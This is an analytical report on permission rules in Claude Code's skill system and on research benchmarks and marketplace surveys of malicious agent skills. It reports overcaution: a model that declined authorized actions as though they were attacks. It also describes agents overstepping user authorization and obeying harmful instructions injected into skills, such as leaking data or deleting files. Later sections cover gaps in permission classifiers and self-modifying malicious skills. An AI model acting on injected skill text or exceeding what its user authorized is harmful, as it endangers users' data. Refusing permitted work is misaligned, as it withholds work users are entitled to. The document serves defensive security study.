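In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` grant covers the turn in which the skill loads, whether the user or the model invoked the skill, and ends with the user's next message. Loading the skill again renews the grant. Deny and ask rules take precedence over it, although Anthropic has had to fix a bug that let a skill's grant bypass an organization's ask rules.

The `allowed-tools` field removes permission prompts for the tools it lists. Despite its name, it doesn't limit a skill to those tools, and every other tool remains available under its usual rules. An older Chinese version of Anthropic's page described the field as a way to restrict a skill, so some existing skills may list tools there for that purpose, although under the current rules this only removes prompts. A separate field, `disallowed-tools`, does remove tools.

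Claude Code doesn't apply the allow rules in a project's settings until the user has accepted a dialog saying that they trust the folder. But it applies the tool permissions in a project skill's `allowed-tools` field without waiting for this, even in a scripted run in a folder that the user has never trusted. Anthropic acknowledges that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises people to review this field before running Claude Code in a repository.

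This inconsistency is hard to justify. An allow rule and a skill's grant can approve the same command, and both can come from a stranger's repository. The skill's grant doesn't last as long and begins only when the skill loads, which reduces the risk somewhat. But if the model is allowed to load the skill on its own, the user doesn't necessarily choose when the grant begins. Since version 2.1.282, organizations have been able to make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills by accepting permission rules only from their central settings. Other users have to inspect the files or restrict the tools with their own rules.

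### One approval for many actions

In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated that approving a skill once could also approve actions the agent took later under the skill's instructions. When users approve a skill, they have usually judged its name and apparent purpose. The later actions may depend on files they haven't opened and choices the model hasn't yet made.

A skill's `allowed-tools` grant now ends when the user sends another message, which narrows the problem. But an agent may spend two hours on one request and make hundreds of calls before then, and a skill that loads near the start keeps its grant throughout. The limit therefore offers less protection during long autonomous tasks, which are what auto mode is for.

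A skill can pre-approve more than it needs. One of Anthropic's examples is a skill that draws a map of a codebase with a bundled Python script. The skill needs to run only that script, but its file approves `Bash(python3 *)`, which matches any Python command. Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic shows a narrower pattern that names the exact script in the skill's folder. With that pattern, approving the skill comes much closer to approving only what it is supposed to do, though a reviewer would still have to read the script.

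Changes to a skill can weaken an approval further. Claude Code watches skill folders and picks up edits during a session. It checks skills synced from claude.ai for new versions about every ten minutes while someone is working. Skill text already in the conversation doesn't change until the skill loads again.

### Grants that auto mode sets aside

Many users had written broad allow rules to avoid prompts before they turned on auto mode. Claude Code checks allow rules before it runs the classifier, so those rules would have let the most powerful commands skip the classifier. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that allow any shell command, any Python command or any script started through a package manager. It keeps narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, and restores the broad ones when the user leaves auto mode.

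Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete, and the `Monitor` tool shows why. `Monitor` watches something in the background, often by running a shell command. Before version 2.1.236, Claude Code suspended broad rules for the shell but left rules for `Monitor` in effect. If a user had allowed every use of `Monitor`, its commands ran without the classifier's review. Claude Code now suspends those rules too, but any new tool that runs commands could create the same gap if its rules are left in effect.

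Anthropic says Claude Code suspends broad allow rules when auto mode begins, but it isn't clear whether this also applies to a skill's `allowed-tools`, which may be granted later. If it does, Python commands under the example skill still go to the classifier. Otherwise, the first step of the decision order allows them, and loading the skill removes part of the protection. Until Anthropic documents this, it seems prudent to assume that the grant might work and to review broad entries before using a skill in auto mode.

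Anthropic deals with subagents more clearly. A subagent's definition file can set its own permission mode, which could make its checks looser than those in the user's session. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and puts each of the subagent's actions through the same decision order. The classifier also checks the task before the subagent starts and the work when it finishes. If it flags the finished work, the only result is a warning attached to the subagent's report, because the actions have already happened.

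These checks also matter for skills that run in a subagent, because Claude Code gives the skill's text to the subagent as its prompt. According to Anthropic's engineering post, once a subagent is running, its assigned task looks like a user request to the classifier. The review before the subagent starts is therefore the best chance to catch a task the user never asked for.

### How often the classifier was wrong

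Anthropic tested the whole pipeline on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go. An action was overeager if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the final column gives 95 percent intervals by Wilson's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion.

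| Actions tested | Error | Published rate | Approximate count | 95 percent interval |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Blocked a harmless call | 0.4% | 40 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 overeager actions | Let the action through | 17% | 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Let the leak through | 5.7% | 57 | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The result for overeager actions is the most relevant to everyday use and the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eleven to nearly one in three. That range holds only if the cases are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed.

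The classifier works in two stages, and most of its misses come from a deliberate decision to accept more of them in return for fewer false alarms. The first stage is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. On its own it would have stopped about 850 of the ordinary calls, while missing 18 of the leaks and three or four of the overeager actions. A slower second stage reasons about the calls the first one flagged. It cleared roughly 810 of the false alarms, but also let through about 39 more leaks and five or six more overeager actions. This is probably a good trade for most programming work, since frequent false alarms would push people toward turning the checks off, but it is less attractive on a machine that holds customer data.

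In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request without agreeing to overwrite the branch's history. Approving a skill once creates a very similar problem, because the user has approved something that doesn't cover the action the agent takes. The current rules address this by requiring the user to name the specific risky action, and they normally count that approval only once. A request to run a skill shouldn't meet that standard for every step in its instructions.

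These figures describe an early version of the system. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The rules have also changed; for example, they once blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch and now generally allow them. Today's error rates could be higher or lower. Anthropic also didn't report separate results for actions that followed from a skill, so the results don't show how well the classifier handles them.

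Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably worse for those who review each action carefully. The test doesn't compare auto mode with what happens when people approve nearly everything and pay only occasional attention.

### EndConversation, an exemption that users can't remove

Claude Code's `EndConversation` tool, which ends the current session, has a much stronger exemption than the skill loader. The model may use it when a user keeps sending abusive messages after a warning, or when a user explicitly asks to end the session and then confirms. According to Anthropic, the tool never prompts for permission, and hooks that inspect other calls don't run for it. Deny and ask rules have no effect on it as long as the agent has any other tool.

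This exemption passes all four of the questions set out earlier, though it may look more worrying than the other because users can't override it. Calling the tool adds no instructions to the conversation, grants no permissions, and loads no text that someone could change after a review. The session then locks, so there are no later actions to check. Anthropic justifies the exemption by saying that the tool never reads or changes files or data, and that a safeguard like this works only if the session can't turn it off.

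Because the tool is exempt from permission checks, a model that misjudges a conversation could end the session and interrupt someone's work. A script that tries to resume the ended session gets an error, but the history remains on disk and the user can start a new session immediately. Anthropic also withholds the tool from subagents, so a helper working on one part of a task can't end the whole session.

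A loaded skill can't remove `EndConversation` either while any other tool remains. Its `disallowed-tools` field can remove almost any tool for the rest of a turn, but not that one.

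## Skill-Inject: an experiment on whether agents obey harmful instructions in skills

The case for exempting a skill loader relies on the gate to stop harmful actions later. The more often agents act on harmful instructions, the more such actions the gate has to stop. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often they do so with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing agents. When the harm depended on context and the agents had no warning, they carried out the instruction added to the skill in 9 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model. Later tests suggest that a few newer models resist considerably better, but that many still don't.

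### Two kinds of harm

Schmotz and colleagues started with 23 skills for work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and health care. They added a harmful instruction to an otherwise legitimate skill and gave an agent an ordinary, harmless task that called for that skill. In the basic version, the attacker controlled only a passage in the body of SKILL.md.

The benchmark has 30 plainly harmful instructions, such as destroying the user's files, which an agent should refuse in any setting. Another 41 are harmful only in some contexts. For example, a company may want every finished report copied to its archive server, but the same transfer is a leak if the server belongs to someone else. Pairing the instructions with tasks gives 76 plainly harmful cases and 126 that depend on context.

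To settle the ambiguous cases, Schmotz and colleagues wrote two policies for each instruction. One authorizes the action, so the agent should carry it out, and the other warns that such actions break the rules. They ran each case with each policy separately and with no policy. Without a policy, the right answer is arguable, and they caution that treating every such action as a failure would confuse security with excessive refusal.

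The warnings should have been fairly easy to apply, since each concerned the exact action the skill requested. But they weren't especially well written, and a careful administrator might have got better results. Both policies opened with the statement that the actions described might seem ambiguous but were necessary, which is an odd way to introduce a prohibition. The published example forbids file transfers to "unapproved destinations" without listing the approved ones.

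### How the agents ran and who judged them

The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running models from its own developer. Each case ran in an isolated container that held only the files for that task. A judge model then examined the agent's output, the working directory and a log of every shell command to decide whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether there was evidence that it had carried out the harmful instruction.

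The command log makes this more reliable than trusting the agent's own account of its work. But Schmotz and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's decisions with human reviewers' decisions, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

### Results where the harm depends on context

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the added instruction. The last column is the authorized rate minus the warned rate, calculated from the published figures.

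| Model | Agent software | No policy | Warned | Authorized | Authorized minus warned |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Codex | 64.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Codex | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 15.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 6.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | −5.8 |
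| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 37.4 | 41.0 | 58.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.7 | 33.1 | 57.6 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 25.9 |

These percentages correspond to 139 cases per condition, slightly more than the 126 in the paper's summary of the benchmark. A larger inconsistency is that the paper's text gives higher rates for the condition without a policy, from 41 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 79 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

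The lower figures are probably the right ones. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) reran 139 Skill-Inject cases in June, and the attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code in 50 of them (36.0 percent). Chance easily explains the difference from the original count of 45, but the text of the original paper gives 52 percent. The original abstract's figure of "up to 80%" also needs some care, because rates that high appear in the detailed results only where the action was authorized, or where an attacker had several tries at a plainly harmful one.

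Warnings sharply reduced how often some models obeyed harmful instructions. GPT-5.2 complied in 42 cases without a warning and 9 with one, and Opus 4.5's count fell from 37 to 10. Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 45 to 34, and part of that drop could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied slightly more often with a warning than without one. Five of the eleven models still carried out more than 40 percent of the instructions that a policy had warned against.

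The last column is arguably more informative than any single rate. An agent that fully understood what it was authorized to do would carry out every approved action and no forbidden one, for a difference of 100 points, and no model reached 30. Opus 4.5 actually carried out approved actions less often than forbidden ones, because it tended to treat the approval itself as part of an attack. Schmotz and colleagues tried other wordings without reliably changing this. (Opus 4.5 had a point, since a policy that endorses exactly the strange thing a skill asks for does look suspicious.)

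A low attack rate can therefore reflect general reluctance more than good judgment. It can also reflect a lack of ability. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rates in the first two columns, but without a policy it completed only 64.8 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 96.1 percent for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

### Results for plainly harmful instructions

Some models also carried out many plainly harmful instructions. In a separate test of 82 such injections, with one run each, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 62.2 percent and Sonnet 4.5 46.3 percent. Sonnet 4.5's rate is higher than its rate for ambiguous instructions without a policy, although the two sets differ too much for a close comparison. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 carried out fewer, at 18.3, 15.9 and 8.5 percent respectively.

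Most of these rates rose when the attacker could try several variations, so a single run understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. Schmotz and colleagues also note that their attacks were simple and not tailored to any particular model or agent.

### Screening a skill before it loads

Schmotz and colleagues also tested something close to a loading check. They gave a model the skill file with any scripts and required it to answer yes or no when asked if it would recommend using the skill.

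Most models distinguished clean skills from injected ones fairly well. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1 percent of the clean skills and only 4.4 percent of those with an injection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was the weakest at detection and recommended 35.3 percent of the injected skills. Sonnet 4.5 rejected 8.8 percent of the clean skills, which would annoy users if each rejection stopped a skill from loading.

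Several of the screeners failed when a policy approved the added action, as the agents had. Gemini 3 Pro recommended 63.2 percent of the injected skills in that case, though it had already recommended 17.6 percent without such a policy. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still recommended none.

Fujinuma and colleagues went a step further and had a model filter each skill before the agent read it. One version filtered skills as the agent requested them, and another rewrote them all in advance. They compared both with warnings in the system prompt, using Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code:

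| Defense | Harmful instruction attempted | User's task completed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| General policy of 48 rules | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Filter at loading time | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Rewriting in advance | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The third row is a best case for warnings, since no real defender would know the attack beforehand, and filtering still did better. Fujinuma and colleagues explain that a warning relies on the agent to police itself after it has read the harmful text, while a filter can remove the text first. This is direct evidence for intervening when a skill is loaded.

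The filter also cut the rate for two other models, from 52.5 percent to 5.0 percent or less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 12.2 to 2.9 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. The share of tasks each model completed fell by four to seven percentage points. Rewriting skills in advance can also discard useful material, and the presentation skill lost about half its content. The filter has no access to the user's task, so it can't assess instructions whose legitimacy depends on that task.

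Good screening results on Skill-Inject probably overstate how well screening would work against a careful attacker. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used skill scanners on attacks refined to look like ordinary skill content. The best configuration detected 55.6 percent of the skills that were harmful from the start, and the worst detected 7.4 percent.

### Why agents can't tell what a skill may ask for

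Schmotz and colleagues conclude that the main failure is that agents lack "an explicit, grounded notion of *context and authorization*" for the actions a skill requests, not that they follow outside instructions in itself. When a skill requests a file transfer, the model has no dependable record of who made the request, what the user agreed to, or where the data may go.

The same group pointed out in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) that defenses that look for instructions in data don't help, because a skill is all instructions. Stricter designs work out the permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. They also fit skills poorly, because a skill is supposed to change what the agent does.

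The small differences between the authorized and warned conditions support this diagnosis but don't settle it, because a model might understand what a policy authorizes and still give the policy less weight than the skill. The policy also reached the models in different ways, through the system prompt for Claude Code and Gemini CLI and through a project file for Codex.

Either failure is a problem when the loader is exempt from permission checks. If nothing examines a skill as it loads, and the model can't reliably tell which of the skill's requests are legitimate, only the action check can stop a harmful action, and it often has less information than the model had. Simple rules will stop many of the plainly harmful actions. For the ambiguous ones, someone must have already specified which destinations and files the action check should accept.

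A check on an agent's actions can also miss biased output, because the agent can produce it without another tool call. Of the 76 attacks that Skill-Inject sorts by category, 19 manipulate or bias the agent's output.

Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skill files as untrusted by default, limiting each skill to the permissions it needs, and requiring context-aware authorization for actions with outside effects. The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with an unconditional exemption for the loader.

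### Later tests on 2026 models

Developers have since replaced all eleven models in the table. The picture for their successors is mixed, partly because each study uses different attacks.

The most encouraging result comes from *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, in which Opus 4.6 acted on instructions planted in a skill's text only 3.3 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 35.0 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 40.0 percent and Sonnet 4.5 75.0 percent. But every model ran scripts bundled with a skill at least 77 percent of the time, usually without inspecting them. Skill-Inject found a similar weakness, and a permission gate usually doesn't inspect scripts either.

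Ning and colleagues built a larger benchmark, SkillHarm, with 879 cases, and judged success with a program that checks whether the harm actually occurred. For skills that were harmful from the start, the rates were:

| Model | Agent software | Harm occurred | Agent explicitly refused |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 27.4% | 37.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 52.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenCode | 48.8% | 20.0% |
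| GLM-5.2 | OpenCode | 52.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | OpenCode | 53.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 63.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 81.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 86.3% | 2.8% |

These rates don't show that models have become worse since Skill-Inject, because Ning and colleagues had a strong model design the attacks and placed them in files that agents often use. In some of the runs without harm, the agent never opened the file. If we count only the runs in which Opus 4.7 used it, the harm rate rises from 27.4 to 41.3 percent. An agent that uses its skills more diligently could therefore be easier to attack.

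Opus 4.7's caution reduced the share of tasks it completed from 61.4 percent with clean skills to 47.6 percent with harmful ones. Most of the other agents completed about as many tasks with harmful skills as with clean ones, so a user who checked only the finished work might notice nothing wrong.

SkillHarm also includes skills that alter their own files during a harmless first task and cause harm when the agent uses them again. Refusals were much rarer for these skills, at 14.1 percent for Opus 4.7 and 2.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. A review at installation would miss the change because it happens later, but pinning should reveal it.

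Ning and colleagues added a warning to the system prompt for a subset of attacks that had usually succeeded, and nearly every agent still failed more than 70 percent of the time. They also had a model approve or block each step as the agent worked, which is a form of action check. This check struggled to catch most of the harmful steps without also blocking many harmless ones.

Other teams' results with Skill-Inject vary. *SkillAttack* (2026) reports lower rates than the original experiment, at most 43 percent for plainly harmful instructions and under 20 percent for those that depend on context. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in the style of Skill-Inject on a more recent model, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, caused harm within two tries in 44.7 percent of cases, even though the agent voiced suspicion in about half of the runs.

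Some models, particularly Anthropic's larger ones, have become much better at resisting harmful text in skills, but not dependably enough to replace a permission check. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Whether permissive settings exaggerate the risk

A defender of the exemption could reply that these experiments test agents with permission checks turned off. In normal use, those checks would block an unfamiliar upload or require a person's approval, so a smaller proportion of harmful skills should do damage than in the benchmark.

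This objection is reasonable, and *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks with one fixed set-up. They can overstate the risk if a user's policy blocks the relevant actions, and understate it if the user has granted broader permissions. For instance, a read-only file policy may neutralize a skill that tries to delete files.

Skill-Inject can't show how large this effect is, because Schmotz and colleagues don't report which permission settings they used and none of their conditions varies them. The three policy conditions change only the text the model reads, so the disappointing results for warnings aren't evidence of how well a gate would work. The benchmark does measure how often the gate would be needed.

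Without a policy, Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions in 32.4 percent of cases. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17 percent of overeager actions. If it reviewed every harmful action here and missed the same share, harm would follow in very roughly 5.5 percent of cases. That estimate is probably too low, because some actions never reach the classifier and its usual mistake was about consent, which is also the question in the ambiguous cases.

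Running the same cases with the loading check and the action check each on or off, in all four combinations, would give a better answer. Fujinuma and colleagues did half of this by varying the loading filter while leaving the action check unchanged. The other half would show how much the action check catches when nothing has examined the skill, and how much the loading check still adds when the action check is working.

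## Public skill marketplaces: how much of what agents can load is harmful

Many agents follow harmful instructions once they load a skill containing them, so it matters how many such skills they could encounter. Published estimates for public marketplaces range from 0.16 percent to nearly half of all skills, mostly because researchers counted different things.

A skill marketplace is a website where people find skills written by strangers. ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw, hosts the skills itself. Others, such as skills.sh, skillsmp.com and skills.rest, mainly list skills in public GitHub repositories.

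### Careless, exploitable and malicious skills

Reports about marketplaces often mix counts of careless, exploitable and malicious skills, three groups that overlap. A careless skill has a flaw that its author probably didn't intend, such as a password left in a file. An exploitable skill does something legitimate that an attacker could turn against the user, such as reading web pages while it has access to private files. A malicious skill is one that its author built to do harm, so only this category depends on intent.

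Scanners are much better at finding dangerous features than at judging intent. A backup skill and a skill that steals files may both read a folder and upload its contents. The high percentages that scans report therefore usually refer to skills with dangerous features, and the share of skills that are malicious is harder to estimate.

### A quarter with a flaw

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025. They dropped duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed. They flagged 8,126 of the remaining 31,132 skills (26.1 percent) for at least one of 14 dangerous patterns.

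A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out candidates, and another language model judged each one. To test this system, two researchers labeled 200 skills by hand. By their labels, 86.7 percent of the system's flags were correct, and it found 82.5 percent of the flawed skills. At that rate, roughly 1,100 of the 8,126 flags are false alarms, though missed skills offset them in the total. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that between 23 and 30 percent of skills are flawed.

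A correct flag means the pattern is present, whatever the author intended. About half of the flagged skills, 12.8 percent of the total, had only low-severity patterns such as software dependencies without a fixed version. Another 8.1 percent had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2 percent had high-severity patterns, which the paper describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent.

That description seems too strong. The severity rating depends only on the pattern, so a security tool that has to read login keys can get the highest rating. When Liu, Wang and colleagues examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. However, the deleted repositories may have included malicious skills that someone had already caught.

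### Snyk's audit

Snyk, a company that sells security scanning, audited 3,984 skills in early February 2026. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the sample as all the skills available on ClawHub plus the 100 most used on skills.sh. The audit used language-model judges and fixed rules, and found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4 percent. These problems were hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Suspicious downloads were the most common, flagged in 10.9 percent of ClawHub skills, but the detector for them can also flag a software release from an unfamiliar GitHub user, which may be harmless.

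The meaning of the audit's other well-known figure, 36.8 percent, is less clear. The technical report describes it as the share of skills with an issue of "another severity level", while a Snyk blog post (2026) describes it as the share with any security issue. If the technical report is right, the share with any security issue could be as high as 50 percent, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

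The blog post's headline calls these 1,467 skills "malicious payloads", but Snyk's reviewers confirmed only 76 malicious skills, about 1.9 percent of the sample. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum.

Snyk reports that the critical detectors produced no false positives on the 100 popular skills from skills.sh. This is weak evidence about obscure skills, which are probably more likely to download things from unfamiliar places. The detectors also caught 90 to 100 percent of the confirmed malicious skills, but reviewers had found those skills among the ones the detectors flagged, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

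### 157 confirmed malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for skills that misbehave when they run. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the same marketplaces as the December study. (In about a month, skillsmp.com had grown from 15,082 skills to 73,193.)

Pattern matching and a language model narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers reviewed all 762 independently. They confirmed 157 as malicious:

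157 / 98,380 = 0.16 percent, or about one skill in 627

False positives are probably rare, and the marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Missed harmful skills are a bigger concern, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds.

The researchers also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. About 1.9 percent were real attacks that the tests had missed. Applied to all 4,130, that would add roughly 80 malicious skills and raise the rate to 0.24 percent. Another 93.2 percent contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated in time. The paper doesn't establish how many of those were malicious, but if a tenth were, the total would more than triple.

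One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills by imitating different brands with the same template. Other collections are similarly concentrated. For example, the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026) came from 50 accounts. One person running a script can therefore sharply raise a marketplace's share of harmful skills, until a moderator removes the account.

### Separating intent from exposure

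In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured intent and exposure separately for the same skills. They scanned 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody used. A language model read each skill's files, and an agent then ran nearly all of the skills in a sandbox.

In the study, 70.2 percent of the listings had at least one consequential capability, such as running shell commands, and 49.0 percent carried some risk if misused. Only 5.4 percent were judged suspicious or malicious. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools, which have legitimate uses, so the share of covertly harmful skills is probably closer to 3.5 percent.

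Of the listings rated benign, reviewers read 140 in full and found no missed threats. But Pandey and colleagues don't report how many of the suspicious and malicious verdicts were correct, so the 5.4 percent could include many false alarms.

Marketplaces' own scanners disagree even more. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that these scanners flagged 46.8 percent of skills on ClawHub, 23 percent on skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory. When they compared 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects the skills came from, only 15 still looked suspicious, because a skill that seems alarming alone often makes sense as part of its project. Those 15 are 0.52 percent of the flagged cases, not of all skills, though the paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point. The method could clear a malicious skill if its author had copied a whole legitimate project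 around it.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that, in its automated verdicts from May 31, 2026, ClawHub rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills suspicious but only 206 malicious. The share counted as harmful therefore depends heavily on whether suspicious skills are included. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, caution that these verdicts don't measure how common malicious skills are.

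The table puts the main results in order. The shares generally fall as the evidence required for malice becomes stricter.

| What the researchers counted | Source | Skills examined | Share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Any consequential capability | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 70.2% |
| Some risk if misused | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 49.0% |
| Automated verdict of "suspicious" | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 37.8% |
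| Any dangerous pattern | Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| A critical problem | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Automated verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 5.4% |
| A high-severity pattern | Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Malice confirmed by hand | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Automated verdict of "malicious" | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 0.3% |
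| Malice confirmed by running the skill and by hand | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 0.16% |

### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

A scan's results also depend on its date, and Snyk's audit came just after a wave of malicious uploads to ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counts 28 malicious skills published between January 27 and 29, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and delivered software that stole passwords and wallet keys. Koi Security named the campaign ClawHavoc.

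According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. Marketplaces removed many of the harmful skills and now scan what they list, but 8 of the 76 that Snyk confirmed were still available when it published its report.

The two groups of uploads total 414 skills, close to the number Snyk's detector flagged for suspicious downloads. This may be a coincidence, but much of the 13.4 percent could come from this campaign. If so, more of Snyk's critical findings were malicious than its 76 confirmed cases suggest, and the rate reflects an unusually bad week.

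Security vendors' percentages for the campaign vary widely. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 percent. *ASTELD* credits Bitdefender with a later count of at least 824 among more than 10,700, or under 8 percent, while Koc and colleagues attribute the 824 to an update by Koi. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's estimate of over 800, "roughly 20%" of the registry. The 8 and 20 percent figures rest on similar counts of malicious skills but different estimates of the registry's size. All three companies sell security products and have some interest in alarming figures, although independent researchers also confirmed many malicious skills on ClawHub.

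These counts don't measure how many people the campaign harmed. Snyk says it doesn't assume every malicious skill led to a compromise. Many of the skills also tried to persuade the user, rather than the agent, to install something. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes a fake companion program presented as a requirement. If the user installs such a program personally, the installation doesn't go through the agent's permission gate.

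### What 1.7 million installs means

The largest published figure for reach is more than 1.7 million, a total from install counters reported by another vendor, Zenity Labs. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills on skills.sh that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The skills were harmless when first listed, but their publisher added harmful instructions on July 11, 2026. Their install counters had reached that total by August 2. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

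The total adds up the counters of several related skills, so someone who installed all of them would have been counted several times. Several of the individual counters were near 300,000, so if people usually installed the skills together, the total would represent about 300,000 installations of the set. The number of affected users would be lower still if some people or automated systems installed the skills repeatedly, and Snyk warns that publishers can inflate download counts.

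Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were, but the skills did collect credentials in its own tests, so the danger was real. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes in its text that the installs aren't unique users, but readers could easily conclude the opposite from its headline.

Counts of copies have the same limitation. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public repositories still contained one malicious kit on November 26, but 413 of them were forks (users' copies of existing GitHub repositories).

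### What the counts imply for an exempt loader

A malicious marketplace skill does harm through an agent only if someone publishes it, a user or agent installs it, the agent loads it, the model follows it, and the permission check lets the resulting action run. The prevalence studies measure how many malicious skills are published, and install counters give a rough idea of how often skills are installed. None of these studies measures how often agents load malicious skills or how often harm follows, so they can't show how much harm exempting the loader has caused.

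These rates indicate how much an exempt loader relies on the other steps. If someone installs 20 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is about 3 percent at the confirmed rate of 0.16 percent, and about 67 percent at 5.4 percent, the automated rate from summer 2026. People don't choose skills at random, and a team that loads only skills it wrote itself can largely ignore both figures. They matter most for an agent that can find and install skills without asking anyone.

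The text that a loader returns is often the harmful part. Of the 632 harmful features that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified in their 157 skills, 84.2 percent were in SKILL.md and 8.5 percent were in scripts or other code. More than half of the 632 came from one prolific publisher, so the proportion may not be typical. Still, the finding weakens the argument that loading is safe because it only returns text.

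Some of the evidence supports the exemption. The most common harmful feature was an instruction to download and run outside code, which a check on shell commands could catch. Pandey and colleagues also found that only 12.7 percent of skills with readable metadata listed any tools to pre-approve. Loading one of the others pre-approves no tools through its metadata, and the permission gate can still check later actions.

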